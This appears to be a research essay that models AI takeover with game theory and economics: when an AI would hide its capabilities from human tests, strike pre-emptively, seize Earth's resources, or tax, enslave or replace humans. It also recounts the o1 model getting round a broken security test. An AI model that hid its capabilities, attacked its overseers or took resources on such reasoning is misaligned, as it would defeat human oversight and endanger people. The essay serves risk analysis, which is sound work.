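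To illustrate how these conditions fit together with made-up numbers, suppose an ordinary AI is worth 1 to humans, a highly capable aligned AI is worth 5, and a highly capable misaligned one is worth −15. If half of the highly capable AIs are misaligned, they are worth −5 on average, so humans halt every AI they recognise as highly capable. If the test catches 20% of the highly capable AIs that hide their capability, humans will let weak-looking AIs run as long as no more than 20% of all the AIs they test are highly capable. Above that level, humans should be suspicious of every AI, including those that look weak, and Mohseni's result no longer holds.

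The AI has little to lose by hiding its capabilities, because humans would halt it whether it was honest or got caught. If it gains 100 from running and loses 1 by hiding, honesty is the better choice only if the test catches more than 99% of attempts to hide. Mohseni concludes that humans should not decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI a reason to hide what it can do.

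But an AI is sometimes safer if it looks strong. In the two-period example, humans attack only if they expect the AI to grow and think its current chance of winning is below 0.38. If humans expect an AI to grow but its chance is already 0.5, it could prevent the attack by proving its strength. The AI does best if humans believe either that it will always be weak or that it is already too strong to attack.

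Convincing humans would be difficult, because an AI with a chance of only 0.3 would also claim to have reached 0.5. Fearon shows that when an announcement carries no penalty, a state facing an opponent of unknown strength usually makes the same demand whatever the opponent announces. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon concludes that a rising state may go to war to show that it is stronger than others realise. An AI could launch a cyberattack for the same purpose, but the attack might start the war it was meant to prevent.

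### Disagreement about who would win

Even without a shift in power, overconfidence can rule out a deal, as in Fearon's $100 example. More generally, no division satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 0.9, humans put theirs at 0.5, and war would cost the AI 0.05 and humans 0.2. The estimates add up to 1.4, which is more than 1.25, so there is no deal.

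Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. The war might be fought over information and computer networks instead of land. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI. AI systems often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, and they may make decisions far faster than humans can.

But as Goldstein acknowledges, both sides could find the outcome hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Fearon argues more strictly that fully rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement requires one side to know something the other doesn't, or to reason badly. Goldstein therefore adds reasons why the estimates might differ. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data. Many people also can't imagine AI as anything but a docile servant, so human leaders may put their own chance of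 winning at 100% and see no need to offer anything.

His third cause of war, after information failures and power shifts, is a lack of focal points, which also affects how destructive a war becomes. Focal points, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, are obvious lines such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Enemies can sometimes limit a war by both respecting such a line. This usually works because each side has something similar to protect, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

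Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. That confidence may be hard to reach without familiar lines.

All of this concerns AI of roughly human-level power, which Goldstein describes as able to carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism. He leaves out much stronger systems, so his finding that war is unusually likely applies only while AI is approaching dominance. Powell's mechanism in particular would have little effect once an AI is dominant. If the AI's chance of winning is already 0.98, that chance can rise by only 0.02, so humans gain almost nothing by striking before it rises.

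### Goldstein's remedies

To prevent information failures, Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI that analyses data as humans do. These steps would help if the danger came from disagreement, but in the two-period example humans attack because they correctly foresee how strong the AI will become. A better forecast would only make them more certain. Measurement could prevent that attack if it showed that the AI's strength was already above 0.38 or would stop growing before it reached 0.82.

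To deal with power shifts, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. This directly addresses the commitment problem, because an AI that will not become much stronger has less reason to break its promises later. But the AI would have a strong motive to resist these limits. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it shifts some power. On Fearon's 1996 result, though, power might shift peacefully in a series of small steps, with humans giving up a little more each time.

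To create focal points, Goldstein suggests making AIs and humans more alike, for instance by separating military from civilian AIs, giving AIs bodies, or setting aside a territory for them, such as Antarctica. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that opponents publish price lists for the damage they did to each other. Each human city might be matched with a group of AI computers. Measures like these could save many lives if a war broke out, but by reducing both sides' expected losses, they would also narrow the bargaining range in Fearon's model.

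Other proposals are meant to make peace more valuable or an uprising harder to organise. Goldstein suggests more trade with AIs, supported by property and contract rights, and a place for them in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. He also recommends using many different AI designs, which might struggle to act together. In Schelling's example, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if they fail to coordinate. Keeping AIs divided lowers their chance of winning but gives them no reason to keep a promise if they later learn to cooperate.

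### A sudden jump, and how the AI would know

If an AI became dominant overnight and nobody had expected it, there would be no dangerous period, because humans could not attack in time and the AI would have no attack to pre-empt. But humans would also have had no chance to secure better terms while they were still strong, so in the two-period example they would be left with at most 0.04.

A jump that humans expect is much more dangerous, because it gives them a strong reason to attack just before it happens. Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to build up strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Humans have less reason to attack if they doubt that the jump will happen. Suppose that in the two-period example, the AI's chance of winning would stay at 0.3 and its cost of war at 0.2 without the jump. Humans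 would then attack only if they put the probability of the jump above about 81%. The dispute over whether AI progress will suddenly accelerate might therefore help to keep the peace, even if it also leaves humans unprepared.

The AI would also be uncertain, because it might not know what weapons or hidden off-switches humans had. But it would not necessarily wait until it was sure. If it thought there was an 80% chance that it was dominant, with w at 0.98, and a 20% chance that w was only 0.3, it would put its overall chance of winning at about 0.84. In the version of Saklakov's model with uncertain victory, that is more than enough for an AI with d = 0.99 to attack if it faces a 1% risk of shutdown in each period and would lose only one period's earnings by attacking. If the shutdown risk were only 0.02%, the AI would need a chance of winning of about 0.99, so it would do better to wait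 and learn more.

An AI would learn the most about whether it can defeat humans by trying its strength against them, but even a small trial would warn them. An AI that hides its abilities has to rely on simulations and guesswork, so it may attack too early and lose, or keep accepting terms it could already refuse.

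## Resources: what it would cost the AI to leave humans alone

An AI that had nothing to fear from humans, now or later, might still attack them to take their resources. People who doubt this often point out that humans live on only one small planet, while a dominant AI could use the rest of the solar system and eventually other stars.

In the discussion under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as AIs take over more of the economy, humans will become easier to harm, but AIs will also have less reason to harm them. He compares humans to hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of a modern person's goals. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to oppose them, but hunter-gatherers don't have that power, so nobody needs to oppose them.

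This suggests that humans might stop being obstacles, but they could still live on land that AIs want. Barnett raises this objection himself, noting that wild animals die when people clear forests, since protecting the animals would be expensive. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities to keep up. AIs may also develop norms against harming weaker agents, because each generation of AIs could expect a stronger one to follow. But a norm that protected only weaker AIs would protect each generation from its successors just as well.

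The forum essay on mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Humans could probably wipe out jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers find it easier to keep away from them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate humans but also easier to avoid them, so the essay concludes that ability alone doesn't settle which it would choose. That seems right if the AI only wants humans out of its way. But if humans hold something useful, the AI gains more by eliminating them than by avoiding them, and that gain matters more as both options become easier. People rarely want to build where jellyfish and plankton live, but they do want rainforest land, and the essay accepts that human indifference has been much worse for the plants and animals there.

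### Earth's share of the Sun

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), puts a number on what an AI would give up by leaving Earth its light. Sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, R = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. That sphere has an area of 4πR². Earth, with a radius r of 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, catches the light on a disc of area πr². Its share is therefore

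πr² / 4πR² = (r / 2R)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, would lose this fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for Earth.

Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare humans with asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. The solar system is so large that an AI would give up only a small fraction of the available resources by sparing humans, but that alone is no reason to spare them if the AI gets nothing in return.

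He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take far more.

Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the AI could also burn the biosphere for fuel. He estimates from memory that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If that were true of the whole planet, burning every living thing would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in 0.4 milliseconds.

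An AI would need matter to make computers, and *On Eating the Sun* (2025) notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass. This share is several thousand times larger than Earth's share of sunlight, but it is still tiny.

### How much risk the gain is worth

A simple calculation, which none of these writers gives, shows how much risk an AI should run for such a small gain. Suppose the AI already holds everything except a share f that belongs to humans, and that it values resources in proportion to their amount. Leaving humans alone is worth 1 − f. If it attacks, it gets everything with probability w and otherwise loses everything, so an attack is worth w. The AI does better by attacking only if

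1 − w < f

Taking Earth's sunlight is worthwhile for the AI only if its risk of losing everything is smaller than the share it would gain. That share, f, is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even a one-in-a-billion risk would be enough reason to leave the sunlight alone.

Very few plans are that safe. The AI might have overlooked a hidden weapon or a rival, or mistaken a simulation for the real world. Christiano suggests that humans could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and offer resources to the ones that behave kindly. If an AI saw a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything by failing such a test, its expected loss would be more than 2,000 times the value of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

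But leaving humans alone may also be risky. Let q be the chance that peace ends with the AI losing everything, perhaps because humans build a rival. The AI may also lose something by fighting even if it wins, c_A, and it may dislike harming people, which can be written as a loss k. If all these quantities are small and measured as fractions of everything there is, the AI attacks when

(1 − w) + c_A + k < f + q

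If q is one in a million, fear gives the AI a far stronger reason to attack than sunlight does. The gain from taking Earth's sunlight would decide the outcome only if the other terms nearly cancelled out. As the AI becomes more dominant, w approaches 1, while c_A and q approach zero. That leaves only k and f, so the outcome depends on whether the AI cares more about humans than about their tiny share.

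The calculation also leaves out bargaining. An AI that wanted Earth's sunlight could demand most of it instead of fighting for it. Each concession would lower f, and so reduce the risk worth taking to seize the rest.

### Bounded and insatiable goals

If the AI values additional resources less as it gets more, the rule changes little. For example, if value grows with the square root of resources, the highest risk worth running falls only from f to f/2. The resource motive disappears completely only if the AI's goal has an upper limit that it has already reached, as might be true of the AI that wants only to run one laboratory well.

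Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect AIs to have insatiable goals. He argues that companies make money from AIs that keep working on hard problems. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example of a persistent AI is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a piece of software during a security test in 2024. A fault in the test had stopped the software from starting, so o1 searched the network, found a way to start a new copy and made it print the secret text it was supposed to steal.

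This is good evidence of persistence, but not of an unlimited drive to acquire more. The model went to great lengths to get one piece of text, and nothing in the story suggests that it would have sought a second. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, contests every pawn but doesn't try to acquire more chessboards.

He has two further arguments that would fill this gap. Training might give an AI a hundred different wants, and if even one had no limit, the AI would always benefit from slightly more energy. An AI with modest goals might also build a more ambitious successor, because doing so would satisfy those goals too. This seems possible, but an AI that was already satisfied could just as well do nothing, and an insatiable successor might take away what it has.

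In the discussion under Barnett's post, Steven Byrnes uses an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to show how an insatiable goal affects obedience to rules. The AI can get some paperclips even if the law forbids it to own property, many more if it can own property, and more still if it can also start pandemics. People see a ban on owning property as oppressive and a ban on starting pandemics as reasonable, but to this AI both just limit the number of paperclips.

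Even a bounded goal may not make an AI safe. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) discusses AIs whose unintended wants humans could satisfy with few resources. According to the paper, there is still a high risk that such AIs would take control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. One possible reason is that an AI that depends on human goodwill can't be certain that humans will keep meeting its needs. If it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing their support, and taking control would remove that risk, it would have over two million times as much to gain as an insatiable AI would from taking Earth's sunlight.

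### Before the AI has left Earth

The figure for sunlight applies to an AI that already captures nearly all of the Sun's output. At the moment of takeover, it would capture almost none. Every large factory, mine and power station is on Earth, and the AI would need some of them to build the first ones in space. By Soares's figure, the biosphere contains enough energy to cover humanity's present energy use for about 240 years. That is tiny compared with the Sun's energy, but it might be very useful to an industry that has just begun to grow.

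If the AI is patient and has no rivals, these early resources matter mainly because they save time. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. It expects AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

The AI would lose very little by waiting a month, mainly a few distant galaxies that the expansion of the universe slowly carries out of reach. If a ten-billionth of all reachable resources disappeared each year, waiting a month would waste about one part in 120 billion.

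But this assumes an extraordinarily patient AI. An AI that cared 3% less about each successive year would lose about 0.25% of the value of its future by waiting a month, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. For the loss to stay below a billionth, the AI would have to care at least half as much about what happens 58 million years from now as about what happens today.

Redwood Research recognises that impatience could undermine its argument, but adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, as in Saklakov's model, and would be more willing to accept a deal. Impatience could therefore make a takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened.

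Competition has a similar effect. If an AI's industry doubles in size every year, a month's delay leaves it 6% smaller than a rival that didn't wait. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves it half the rival's size. AIs as a group might lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but one of them could lose most of its share. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Competing AIs could also agree to all accept the delay, but Redwood Research allows that they might fail to coordinate.

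The risk worth running depends heavily on which of these situations the AI is in:

| What the AI would gain | Share of what it values (f) | Highest risk of losing everything worth running |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, when it has the rest of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| Earth's matter, when it has the rest of the solar system | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1 in 330,000 |
| One month, when it cares 3% less about each later year | 0.0025 | about 1 in 400 |
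| One month, in a race where industry doubles monthly | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |

The last row assumes that the AI cares only about how big it is compared with a rival that doesn't wait. None of the rows accounts for the possibility that humans could stop the AI from ever leaving Earth. If they could, the AI might lose everything beyond Earth, and its motive for attacking would be fear more than greed.

### Harm as a side effect

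An AI could kill everyone without wanting anything that humans own. Soares's example is a Dyson sphere, which would block Earth's sunlight and freeze the planet. Christiano thinks pollution and climate damage from rapid industrial growth are more plausible and more important, since they could come much earlier.

Heat alone might become a problem within about a decade if an AI expanded its industry quickly. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose an AI ran its industry on fusion power, starting from humanity's present energy use and doubling it every year. After roughly nine years, the industry would be releasing a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the surface by about 6°C, not counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour, and four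 years later the oceans would be close to boiling.

The AI could prevent most of this by moving its industry to the Moon or the asteroids, where there is no biosphere to damage. This might involve only the short delay that Christiano and Redwood Research describe, but the AI would still have to choose to accept it. If it took the Sun apart for its matter, it would also have to choose to keep people alive by supplying Earth with artificial light, because merely leaving them alone would kill them. Jellyfish and plankton survive human indifference only because the sea stays habitable without anyone's help.

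Even an AI that wanted to save people might not save the planet. Redwood Research expects that preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, which would take more than scanning their brains and running them as software. It thinks scanning might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. If preserving Earth took a billionth, an AI willing to devote a hundred-billionth to human survival could scan everyone but not preserve the planet. Redwood Research counts being scanned as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

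In a 2026 reply to Redwood Research, John Clark Levin doubts that many people would die passively as industry spread. He expects them to fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. An AI that didn't set out to attack anyone could therefore end up in a war over the damage it was causing. Partly for this reason, Levin thinks a middling death toll is less likely than either relatively few deaths or extinction.

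### Would a very small degree of care be enough?

Soares says repeatedly that his argument applies to an AI that is completely indifferent to humans, and he takes Christiano to accept it for that case. They disagree about how likely complete indifference is, which is the key question because even a slight preference could decide the outcome.

Christiano observes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in and even treating fictional characters well. Training shapes an AI's preferences messily and unpredictably, so there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Christiano thinks the chance that it would care at least slightly could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

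Yudkowsky's argument about a hundred different wants also relies on the AI having messy preferences. From this he predicts that at least one want will have no limit, while Christiano predicts at least a weak wish for people to survive. The two predictions are compatible, since an AI with both wants would take almost everything and leave humans enough to live on.

Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something *like* humans, but it might replace humans with a version it preferred. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up changing it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals.

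In a later exchange, Christiano argued that evolution had made humans somewhat kind to weaker creatures without aiming to, and that training AIs to imitate people and seem kind might do the same. Soares doubted that humans are kind in the way that matters here. He might spend $5 to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same $5 could help fish develop into beings that understand friendship. If AIs reason like this, humans won't be safe just because keeping them alive takes few resources, since the AI could use those resources for something it likes better.

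A commenter under Soares's post suggested a way around this problem. An AI that learned its values from human culture might respect the boundaries of any being that already existed. It would have no drive to create humans, and so none to replace them with improved ones, but it would leave existing humans alone. Another commenter doubted that such a value would last, because a preference that protects people while an AI is fairly weak may stop protecting them when a far more capable AI pursues it to the extreme.

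An AI that doesn't care about humans might still spare them if someone else paid it to. Soares grants that an AI might store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens, who could then revive the people. But he points out that this isn't the kind of survival people have in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them.

Redwood Research estimates an 85% or so chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from its own values or from such trades. It gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail because the AI was impatient, caught in a race or never got around to acting on it. Allowing for the chance that the motive is strong, it estimates that industrial expansion after a takeover would kill a large fraction of people in about 25% of cases and everyone in 15%. Small preferences could also lead an AI to harm people. Redwood Research adds an 8% chance that an AI would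 kill many people because it actively wanted to, or would change them so much that it amounted to killing them.

One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even a little about humans was at most 10–15%, and that most of this came from possible trade with aliens. These numbers are guesses, and the gap between 85% and 15% shows how little anyone knows about what an AI would value after a takeover.

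The same reader described what slight care might look like. Suppose an AI loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself and gains 10 from a star that it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would slow its expansion to spare them. But it would never give them a star, because it gets a hundred times as much value from using the star itself. An AI therefore has to care more about humans to share wealth with them than to spare their lives. Mohseni derives a formula for how much care is needed in his own model.

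## Human output: why a dominant AI might tax instead of destroy

An AI that killed or impoverished humans would lose whatever they would have gone on to produce. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson argues that this loss could restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight, even if humans could not resist it. He imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He first assumes that humans can punish the AI, then removes their protections one at a time.

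### Punishment and escape

While humans can still punish the AI, it has to choose between buying zinc and stealing it. Stealing is cheaper unless humans respond by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a limit on the AI's electricity or the loss of its internet access. They will do this only if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by tolerating the theft. If the stolen zinc is worth 5 to them and they would lose 3 by punishing the AI, their threat is credible and the AI buys. If they would lose 8, they do better to let the theft go, and an AI that knows this will steal. Thompson accepts that humans might tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime. Even when punishment would lose humans only 3, an AI could exploit this by stealing zinc worth 2 at a time, if humans judged each theft separately.

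This is ordinary deterrence, so it stops working once the AI can evade any punishment. Humans might still be able to leave, though. Thompson imagines several equally strong AIs that each control their own area. If one takes everything, people move some of their production to an area where another AI takes less. To keep that production, the first AI may take only part of it. This resembles the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which towns compete for residents who can move away.

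But the threat to leave only works on an AI that wants people's labour. An AI that mainly wanted the land would lose little if the miners left, because it would still have the zinc deposit. People would also need somewhere better to go. A rival AI might take less because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent, but the AIs might also agree not to compete.

### A ruler with a lasting stake

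If the AIs do collude, or one is much stronger than the rest, people have nowhere to go. Here Thompson borrows a theory of dictatorship from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). The theory grew out of a puzzle about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his subjects heavily but also fought off bandits. Most of them apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon left.

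Olson explains this by distinguishing roving bandits from stationary ones. A roving bandit takes everything, because someone else will take whatever he leaves. People then have no reason to make more than they need, so there is soon little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take more in the long run by taking only part of what people make. He also gains from preventing murder and keeping order, since his victims are his source of income. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest, and compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle rather than a wolf hunting elk.

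The ruler doesn't take everything because people produce less when they are taxed more. Suppose people would make 16 units of zinc per period if nobody taxed them, and that their output falls in proportion to the tax rate. At a rate of 25%, they make 12 units and the ruler takes 3. At 50%, they make 8 and the ruler takes 4. At 75%, they make 4 and the ruler takes 3. A ruler who wants as much zinc as possible therefore sets the rate at 50%.

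An AI that controls these people could also seize everything at once. It would get the 8 units they had just made and perhaps 2 more from their stores, but afterwards they would make very little. Let S be the first seizure, s what the AI can seize in each later period, and T the tax it could collect in every period instead. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d) to the AI, while seizing everything is worth S + ds/(1 − d). It does at least as well by taxing if

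T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI taxes if d is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. If it seizes everything, it gains 6 now but loses 3 in every later period. At that threshold, the later losses have a present value of 6, equal to the immediate gain. For a more patient AI, their present value would be higher.

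Buying the zinc is never the AI's best choice here, because it can take the same zinc without paying. Thompson describes the tax as a kind of theft, since humans get nothing in return. The AI seizes human property indefinitely, and people survive because it seizes less than it could.

### How well a taxing AI would treat people

In Olson's theory, the share of income such a ruler takes also determines how much he spends on the population. A ruler who takes a third of all income gets a third of any increase, so he spends on public goods until the last dollar spent raises national income by three dollars. An AI that took half of everything would pay for a clinic costing 1 unit only if the patients then produced at least 2 more units. It might pay for children's schooling, because they would work later, but it would get nothing back from caring for people who could never work again.

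Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would be a "rational slave-owner", and if it was patient it would give them food, health care and education whenever that increased what it could extract from them. It would also avoid torture if torture made them less productive. He concludes that the AI's own interest would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. The AI would still have reason to be cruel when it gained from cruelty, such as by working people to exhaustion when raising new workers took few resources.

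*Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) objects that much of Olson's argument assumes a ruler who roughly maximises profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. The objection may be weaker against Thompson's AI than against Olson's dictators. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have no reason to sacrifice zinc for an ideology or to humiliate a rival. But a real AI might not have such a simple goal, and one that disliked or feared humans might destroy output it could have taxed.

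### Patience and rivals

Thompson expects the AI to be patient enough to tax humans instead of destroying them, because a digital system can have backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't make an AI care about its future. Training could produce a system that would run for centuries and still pursue only short-term gains.

He therefore warns that building AIs with short-term goals could backfire. Other researchers have proposed such goals to make AIs less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Impatience does make an attack less likely in Saklakov's model of fear, but in Thompson's model it makes an AI more likely to seize everything. With the numbers used here, an AI with d = 0.8 is patient enough to tax people, and it would tolerate a 1% risk of shutdown per period rather than attack, even if it lost only one period's earnings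 by attacking. An AI with d = 0.5 would tolerate that risk too, but it would take everything people had.

Even a patient ruler may act like an impatient one if it might lose its territory. Olson points out that when war makes a ruler unsure of his borders, his time horizon for any particular territory shortens, and a ruler with no reason to care about future output behaves like a roving bandit. An AI with d = 0.99 would do better to seize everything immediately if it had more than about a one-in-three chance in each period of losing its territory to a rival. Rival AIs may give people somewhere to flee, but they also give the local AI a reason to rob its people before it loses the territory.

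People may not believe they are safe even if the AI is patient. They would invest more if they trusted it to keep taxes low, so Thompson suggests that the AI might gain by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a limit on its share. Olson saw that dictators have the same incentive, but he thought their promises could never be completely credible because an absolute ruler can overrule any judge.

### Trade when the AI can take only once

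If many AIs had weak claims to the same territory, each might expect only one chance to take from the humans there and so have no long-term interest in their output. Thompson argues that humans could still protect themselves by keeping very little worth stealing. For example, an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, but it can pay people in advance to mine it.

Suppose the AI would gain 10 by stealing a large stock of zinc, 5 by buying it, 4 by ignoring humans and doing something else, and 1 by stealing only the zinc people need to live on. If people mine a large stock, the AI steals it. If they mine only what they need, stealing is the AI's worst option. It can then ignore them and gain 4, or pay now for a large stock that arrives later. The later zinc is worth 5d to the AI today, where d is the fraction of a future gain's value that it has today. The AI pays in advance if d is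 at least 0.8, and otherwise leaves people alone in poverty.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans of traders, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax. They had better weapons than most of the villages they visited and could return to the coast before anyone caught them. Villagers kept few goods in stock, took payment in advance and supplied the goods over the following months or years. A trader who was owed goods therefore had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

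Leeson also found limits to this protection. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest until they had a buyer, but they couldn't do the same with livestock or themselves. Credit agreements rarely appear in travellers' reports from the first half of the century, when caravans wanted slaves, but become common in the second half, when caravans mostly wanted ivory, rubber and wax. An AI that wanted future inventions or repairs would be like the later caravans, while one that wanted farmland, power stations or chip factories would be more like the slave traders, because those things already exist.

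The form of payment also matters. The caravans often paid in alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which villagers used up quickly, leaving nothing to take back. An AI that paid with a power station could take the station back once the zinc arrived.

Thompson assumes that humans would keep their side of the bargain, because the AI would seize what little they had if they didn't. But he also assumes that the advance payment would benefit them equally whether or not they did the work. If mining the zinc were worse for them than losing their few remaining possessions, they would take the payment and do nothing. Keeping their stocks low would make theft unprofitable, but it would also leave the AI less to seize if they cheated.

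A dominant AI could remove that temptation by threatening people, but then it might not need to pay them. It could order them to mine the zinc and punish anyone who refused. The credit argument is therefore strongest when threats are ineffective or take more effort than payment, for example when an AI wants careful work that it can't easily check.

### Do all three protections have to fail?

Thompson concludes that a credible enough threat of penalties from humans, a good enough chance for them to escape, or a patient enough AI would each prevent the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything.

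His models don't quite support this. Even when people can leave, the AI skims instead of seizing only if it is patient enough, under the same condition as the AI that taxes them. At d = 0.5, seizing 10 now and 1 in each later period is worth 11 to it, while skimming 4 in every period is worth only 8. It would therefore take everything, and being able to leave would help people only afterwards.

Thompson also describes each case as worse for humans than the one before, which doesn't fit his payoffs. The AI with a lasting stake leaves humans with a loss whether it taxes them or takes everything. The AI with a single chance either pays them, which gives them their highest payoff, or ignores them, which is still better than a loss. This happens because humans make no choices in his taxation model, but in his credit model they decide how much to produce before the AI acts. If people under a taxing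 AI could also agree to work only for their own needs, they might get better terms.

### Replacing the humans

All of these models leave out the possibility that the AI has a better use for the mines than letting humans work them. Thompson's AI can trade with people, tax them, skim from them, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't work the mines with its own machines.

Adding this option changes the result. Suppose the AI can seize the 10 units that people have now and replace them with machines at a one-time cost of 30. From the next period on, the machines give it 6 units per period, after covering their own upkeep. Replacing humans is then better for the AI than taxing them if

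10 − 30 + 6d/(1 − d) > 4/(1 − d)

which is true when d is above 24/26, or about 0.92. The table compares the AI's three options at different levels of patience.

| Discount factor (d) | Value of taxing | Value of seizing everything | Value of replacing humans | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | −14 | seize |
| 0.8 | 20 | 14 | 4 | tax |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 34 | tax |
| 0.95 | 80 | 29 | 94 | replace |
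| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 574 | replace |

So patience protects humans only up to a point. The AI needs a d of at least 0.67 to find taxing worthwhile, but above 0.92 it is patient enough to invest in getting rid of humans. If Thompson is right that a superintelligent AI would be extremely patient, it would probably be in the bottom rows of the table.

A higher cost of replacement would mainly affect less patient AIs. If the cost were 300 instead of 30, an AI with d above 0.993 would still replace humans. For an AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, the choice depends on whether the machines would give it more than 4 per period. If they wouldn't, replacement wouldn't be worthwhile, however patient the AI was.

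But a lower cost can remove the protection entirely. If the cost falls to 10, the AI replaces humans whenever d is above 0.67, the same level at which it would otherwise start to tax them. An AI that taxed people while its machines were expensive might use the revenue to develop cheaper ones. Human output would then protect people best soon after a takeover, when the AI still had few robots and factories.

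The machines don't have to be more productive than humans, either. In the earlier example, people make 8 units and pay half in tax. Replacing them with machines that make 6 would reduce total output, but the AI would prefer the machines because it would keep all 6. People could in principle save themselves by paying more. An AI with d = 0.99 would keep them if it received 5.74 units per period, leaving them 2.26 of the 8 they make. But a higher tax rate wouldn't raise that much, because people would work less. Each person would have to work hard for almost no personal reward so that the AI would spare everyone, and Olson argues that large groups rarely manage this voluntarily. In a society of a million, a person who works harder bears the whole burden of that effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit.

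### Comparative advantage

Thompson argues that even an AI that could mine zinc better than humans might leave the mining to them, because it might have something more valuable to do, such as designing spacecraft. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 units of zinc or 50 designs, while a human can make 1 unit of zinc or a hundredth of a design. The AI gives up half a design for each unit of zinc it makes, and the human gives up only a hundredth. If the AI pays the human a tenth of a design per unit, both do better than they would alone.

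This example shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that one side might do even better by killing the other and taking its belongings. The example also assumes a fixed amount of AI labour. If the food, land and energy that support a human for an hour could instead run the AI for an extra minute, it would make about 1.7 units of zinc, more than the human makes in the hour. The human would be a worse use of those resources if the same resources could run the AI for more than 36 seconds.

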